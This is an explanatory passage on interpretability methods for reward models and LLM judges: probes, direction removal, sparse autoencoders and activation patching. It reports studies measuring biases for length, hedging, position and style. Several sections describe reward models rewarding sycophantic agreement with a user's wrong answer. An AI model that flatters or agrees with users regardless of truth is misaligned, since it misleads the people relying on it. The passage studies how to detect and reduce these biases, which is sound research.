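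A developer can find missing criteria by reading the pairs that a rubric gets wrong. If ARGO's judge and the reward model disagree on 24 percent of pairs, the developer can read the ones where the reward model was most confident. Some will share an attribute that the developer can add to the list before fitting again. Others may have nothing in common that a reader can name, and for those the developer needs a method that doesn't start from words.

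## Reading the reward model's internals

A developer who has a reward model's weights can also look for its preferences inside the network, including preferences that nobody has put into words. As the model processes an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 activations per token. A scalar reward model computes its score from the last layer's activations at the final token.

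Researchers study a reward model's activations mainly with probes and attribution. A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute of the text, such as its length, from the activations. Attribution divides the score among parts of the network or its activations. A successful probe for flattery shows that the model represents flattery, but not that flattery affects the score.

### What a probe shows

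Fein and colleagues build their probes from pairs of answers that differ in one attribute. They take the average activations of the answers with the attribute, subtract the average for those without it, and scale the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

The result $p$ is a direction in the space of activations. For a new answer with activations $h$, the dot product $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly the attribute is present.

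Suppose, for example, that $h$ has only two numbers, the first tracking length and the second correctness. A long correct answer has $h = (5, 2)$ and a short correct one has $h = (1, 2)$. The probe $p = (1, 0)$ reads their lengths as 5 and 1. But if the score is the dot product of $h$ with the weights $w = (0, 1)$, both answers score 2, so length has no effect on the score even though the probe can read it. This can easily happen because reward models start out as language models, which represent many things about a text that have no bearing on its quality.

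*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that a probe can read some information from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. The paper gives evidence for only the first two.

The researchers tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, worse than guessing. A probe trained on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6 percent of the time. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9 percent, so the probe might have been detecting length. But when the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for one trained on shuffled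 labels. The activations therefore contained information about which answer people preferred, even though the verdicts often went the other way.

### Removing a direction

To find out whether the score depends on a direction, a developer can delete it from the activations and compute the score again:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. If the score is $w \cdot h + b$, the deletion changes it by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. For example, if $p \cdot h$ is 3 and $w \cdot p$ is 0.4, complete removal lowers the score by 1.2 points. In the two-number example above, $w \cdot p$ is 0, so removing length doesn't change the score.

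Fein and colleagues applied this to five scalar reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa. For length, they used school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions. The table gives the share of problems on which it did so, before and after the removal of the length direction:

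| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

After the length direction was removed, the DeBERTa model did no better than guessing, even when the correct answer was padded. Removing the direction shrank a penalty on long answers by about three-quarters in three of the newer models, but made no significant difference to Skywork-V2-8B.

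A direction found on maths problems may not work on other text. On RewardBench 2, the Allen Institute model's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with length, and removing the maths direction increased this to 0.44. When the researchers later tested the models on general requests, they built new probes from similar requests. With these probes, the average strength of the correlation between score and length, among 64 answers to the same prompt, fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

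Removal was more complete for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and removal reduced this loss to about zero. It also did some harm. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-V2-8B had scored the direct wording higher almost every time, whether or not it could identify the right answer. After removal, it scored the direct wording higher for 65 percent of the questions it got right and 34 percent of those it got wrong. The drop on questions it got wrong is an improvement, but the drop on questions it got right made the model worse, because a direct correct answer should score higher than a hedged one.

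Removing too much of the confidence directions can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with the model's own accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation for Skywork-V2-8B unchanged.

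Removal reduced position bias in only some models. The prompt listed several options, and the researchers measured how a model's accuracy changed when the correct option moved. On multiple-choice maths, removal cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but left Skywork-V2-8B's at about 7.6.

Sycophancy was hard to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model otherwise got right, and the models then favoured the user's answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. On MMLU, removing the agreement direction lowered this rate from 50 to 36 percent for the Allen Institute model. But it also lowered how often the model followed the user when the user was right and the model was wrong, from 83 to 37 percent. On maths, both rates got worse. A classifier trained on the activations could barely distinguish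 agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, which would explain why removing one direction couldn't eliminate the first without affecting the second.

The researchers also class a preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to removal. Each reward model's scores correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled a given language model's output, with an average strength of about 0.1 and a maximum of 0.37. However, the researchers don't report how the scores change when a style direction is removed. In four of the five models, a classifier for style dropped to near chance after they deleted one direction, much as it did for length. The evidence that the style preference resists removal is therefore weaker than the evidence that sycophancy does.

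None of this reduced general accuracy much. Removing the length direction lowered the five models' average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

### Dividing a score among features

A probe needs someone to choose the attribute first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of features from the activations and describes each answer with a small number of them. Feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and, for each answer, an activation $f_i$ that measures how strongly it is present:

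$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + c + e$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Putting this into $r = w \cdot h + b$ divides the score among the features:

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + (w \cdot c + b) + w \cdot e$$

Each feature contributes its activation times $w \cdot d_i$, which is the number of points it adds per unit of activation. Suppose an invented reward model has three features that matter, and it scores two answers to the same question:

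| | Points per unit | Activation in A | Activation in B | Points for A | Points for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Hedging | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Score | | | | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Answer A leads by 1.7 points. Flattery adds 1.2 to that lead, length adds 0.9, and the error subtracts 0.4. The model also penalises hedging, but this lowers each answer's score by one point and so doesn't affect the verdict. There would be little reason to mention hedging in a critique of the pair.

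The error is more than half of B's score. It may include a further effect of length, or a preference that none of the features captures, such as one for triple spaces.

The table also doesn't predict what an edit would do. Deleting a flattering sentence from A would shorten it too, and could change other features. The arithmetic is exact only for the activations that go straight into the reward head, because later layers transform earlier activations.

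### Features found in reward models

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the reconstruction error by building a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They cut a Llama model off halfway through its layers, attached an autoencoder's features there, and trained a weight for each feature on preference pairs. GPT-4o then named each feature based on texts that activated it. For example, a feature named for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

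To test whether such a feature controls the score, researchers multiplied the weight of one associated with safety by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers.

The score has an exact formula, but interpreting it depends on the features' names, which are less reliable than the weights and may be wrong. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as "Ethical considerations". Its example texts include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who trusted the name would conclude that the model rewards ethics, when it may partly reward a stock closing line, much like Skywork-V2-8B's preference for "Hope this helps!"

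Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, had people check some of GPT-4o's judgments. Its ratings of how relevant a feature was to safety were identical to human ratings for more than 80 percent of 500 features. Rating relevance is a simpler task than describing a feature from scratch.

They rank features by how much more active they are in preferred answers than in rejected ones. This ranking doesn't use $w$, so, like lift, it can't show that a feature affects the score. To test the features, they used 32 of them to find the preference pairs that mattered most for learning safety, then reversed the labels of some of those pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at safety but not at ordinary chat. So the features identified the data that mattered for safety, which is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the original model's score depended on those features.

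An experiment on an older preference model with about 7 billion parameters found features related to sycophancy. On simple factual questions, an answer scored much higher if it said the user was right and the assistant wrong. Three features responded to phrases such as "I stand corrected" and "You're right". Removing all three eliminated only part of the increase in score.

### Attribution compared with intervention

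Attribution can also divide the score among parts of the network. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, and the reward head computes the score from the final total. The score is therefore the sum of each part's output, measured along $w$.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared attribution with activation patching, in which a developer replaces one part's output with its output for a different answer and runs the rest of the network again. If attribution identified the parts that matter, the two methods should rank them similarly. The rankings did not match in either of the 8-billion-parameter models tested, which were an older Skywork model and ArmoRM, a model that combines 19 objectives. The average rank correlation across 64 parts was −0.26 for Skywork and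 −0.03 for ArmoRM.

For one Skywork pair about helpfulness, attribution gave the most credit to the last three MLPs, with 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Patching had the largest effects in the first two layers, including 30.3 points for the first MLP. The difference makes sense because every later layer depends on the early ones, while the last layers mostly write out a result that other parts have computed.

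For each model, the comparison used only one answer pair for each of three qualities, probably because patching every part took about 30 minutes per pair. An effect of 30 points is nearly five times the average gap between the two answers in a helpfulness pair, so the patch may have created activations that no real answer would produce. That would exaggerate the importance of the early layers.

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a much larger comparison and found a weak positive correlation between a part's attribution and the effect of disabling it. The correlation was 0.31 across 41 judges and 0.32 for scalar reward models. They estimate that 82 percent of the effect they traced passed through other parts of the network, which attribution doesn't count. Attribution is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but only an intervention can show that a part matters.

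The names of directions need the same caution as the names of features. Nadaf built directions for six concepts and added each to the Skywork model's activations. The directions for confidence and hedging raised the score by similar amounts, although they are supposed to be opposites. The agreement direction also raised the score, even though the model had strongly penalised sycophancy in a small test with edited text. All six directions pointed partly the same way as $w$, so they may share something, such as general quality, that has little to do with their names.

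### Where the verdict forms

Researchers can look for where a verdict forms by applying the final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers. In the Skywork model Nadaf studied, half of the final score difference between two answers did not appear until about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, half had appeared by 64 to 78 percent of the way through, depending on which quality was scored.

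A verdict can be settled before this method detects it. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that patching could reliably reverse a judge's choice between two answers from a median of 58 percent of the way through the network, but the final step could not decode the verdict until about 91 percent. Patching worked at the earlier depth in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The middle layers seem to hold the verdict in a form that later layers can use but the final step can't yet decode. These depths are approximate because the researchers patched at only ten points in each network. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the verdict formed later, in the last tenth of the network.

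The last layers can also change the outcome. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced both kinds of answer to shared parts of the network in the middle and later layers, followed by separate parts that produced the number or the word. In a grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, and the other 14 served only one. A reward model may therefore show different preferences when it gives scores from 1 to 5 than when it picks a winner.

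*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how irrelevant cues affect scores from 1 to 10. The researchers changed only the presentation of an answer, for instance by adding a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found it unhelpful. That note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. Even a note that 92 percent had found the answer helpful lowered them by about half a point.

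In three open models, each kind of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction, which became clearer in later layers. Adding this direction to the activations of an unedited answer changed its score as the cue would have. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different cue had an effect in between, so the biases are partly shared. Xu and colleagues show that moving the activations this way is enough to move the score, but they don't claim that the judge normally uses these directions.

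Mukherjee and Sitaram reduced position bias by 33 to 54 percent by disabling a few attention heads. Disabling random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. They also removed the length direction, which lowered their measure of length bias from 0.41 to slightly below zero, but the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before.

### The same bias in activations and in critiques

Internals and critiques can reveal different things about one bias. The middle column below gives wording that a generative reward model might plausibly use, and the right column gives what Fein and colleagues found in scalar models:

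| Bias | Possible wording in a critique | Finding from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Thorough", or "too long" | One direction carries much of the effect in most models, and may reward or penalise length |
| Hedging | "Fails to commit to an answer" | The penalty applied even when the model could not identify the right answer |
| Sycophancy | "Supportive of the user" | Agreement with right and wrong users looks nearly the same |

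For hedging, the complaint in the critique is reasonable, but the intervention shows that the model makes it indiscriminately. For sycophancy, the critique may be more useful, because the model can state in it that the user was wrong, and a developer can check that claim. Anyone who can run the model can also read its critiques, whereas probes and patching require its weights, which companies often keep private.

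None of the studies described here checks a model's written critiques against its activations. Even the work on judges looks at scores and verdicts, and Xu and colleagues had their judges score without written reasoning by default. A developer with a generative reward model could make the comparison by removing the length direction while the model writes its critique and gives its verdict. Suppose that, in invented results, padded answers beat plain ones 62 percent of the time:

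| | Padded answer wins | Critique calls it "thorough" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 62% | 45% |
| Direction removed, first possible result | 50% | 12% |
| Direction removed, second possible result | 50% | 44% |

In both cases the preference for padding disappears. In the first, most of the praise disappears too, so this model was mostly using "thorough" to mean "long". In the second, the praise stays, so it doesn't depend on the direction that had affected the verdict, and mining the critiques would give almost the same list of preferences before and after the bias was removed.

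The developer could use the same model to test whether the verdict forms before the critique. They would train a probe on the activations just before the critique's first word and measure how often it predicts the final verdict. A high success rate would not be enough evidence, because the probe might be relying on obvious differences between the answers that the critique later discusses. The developer would then need to patch those early activations, keep the critique's text fixed, and check whether the verdict changes.
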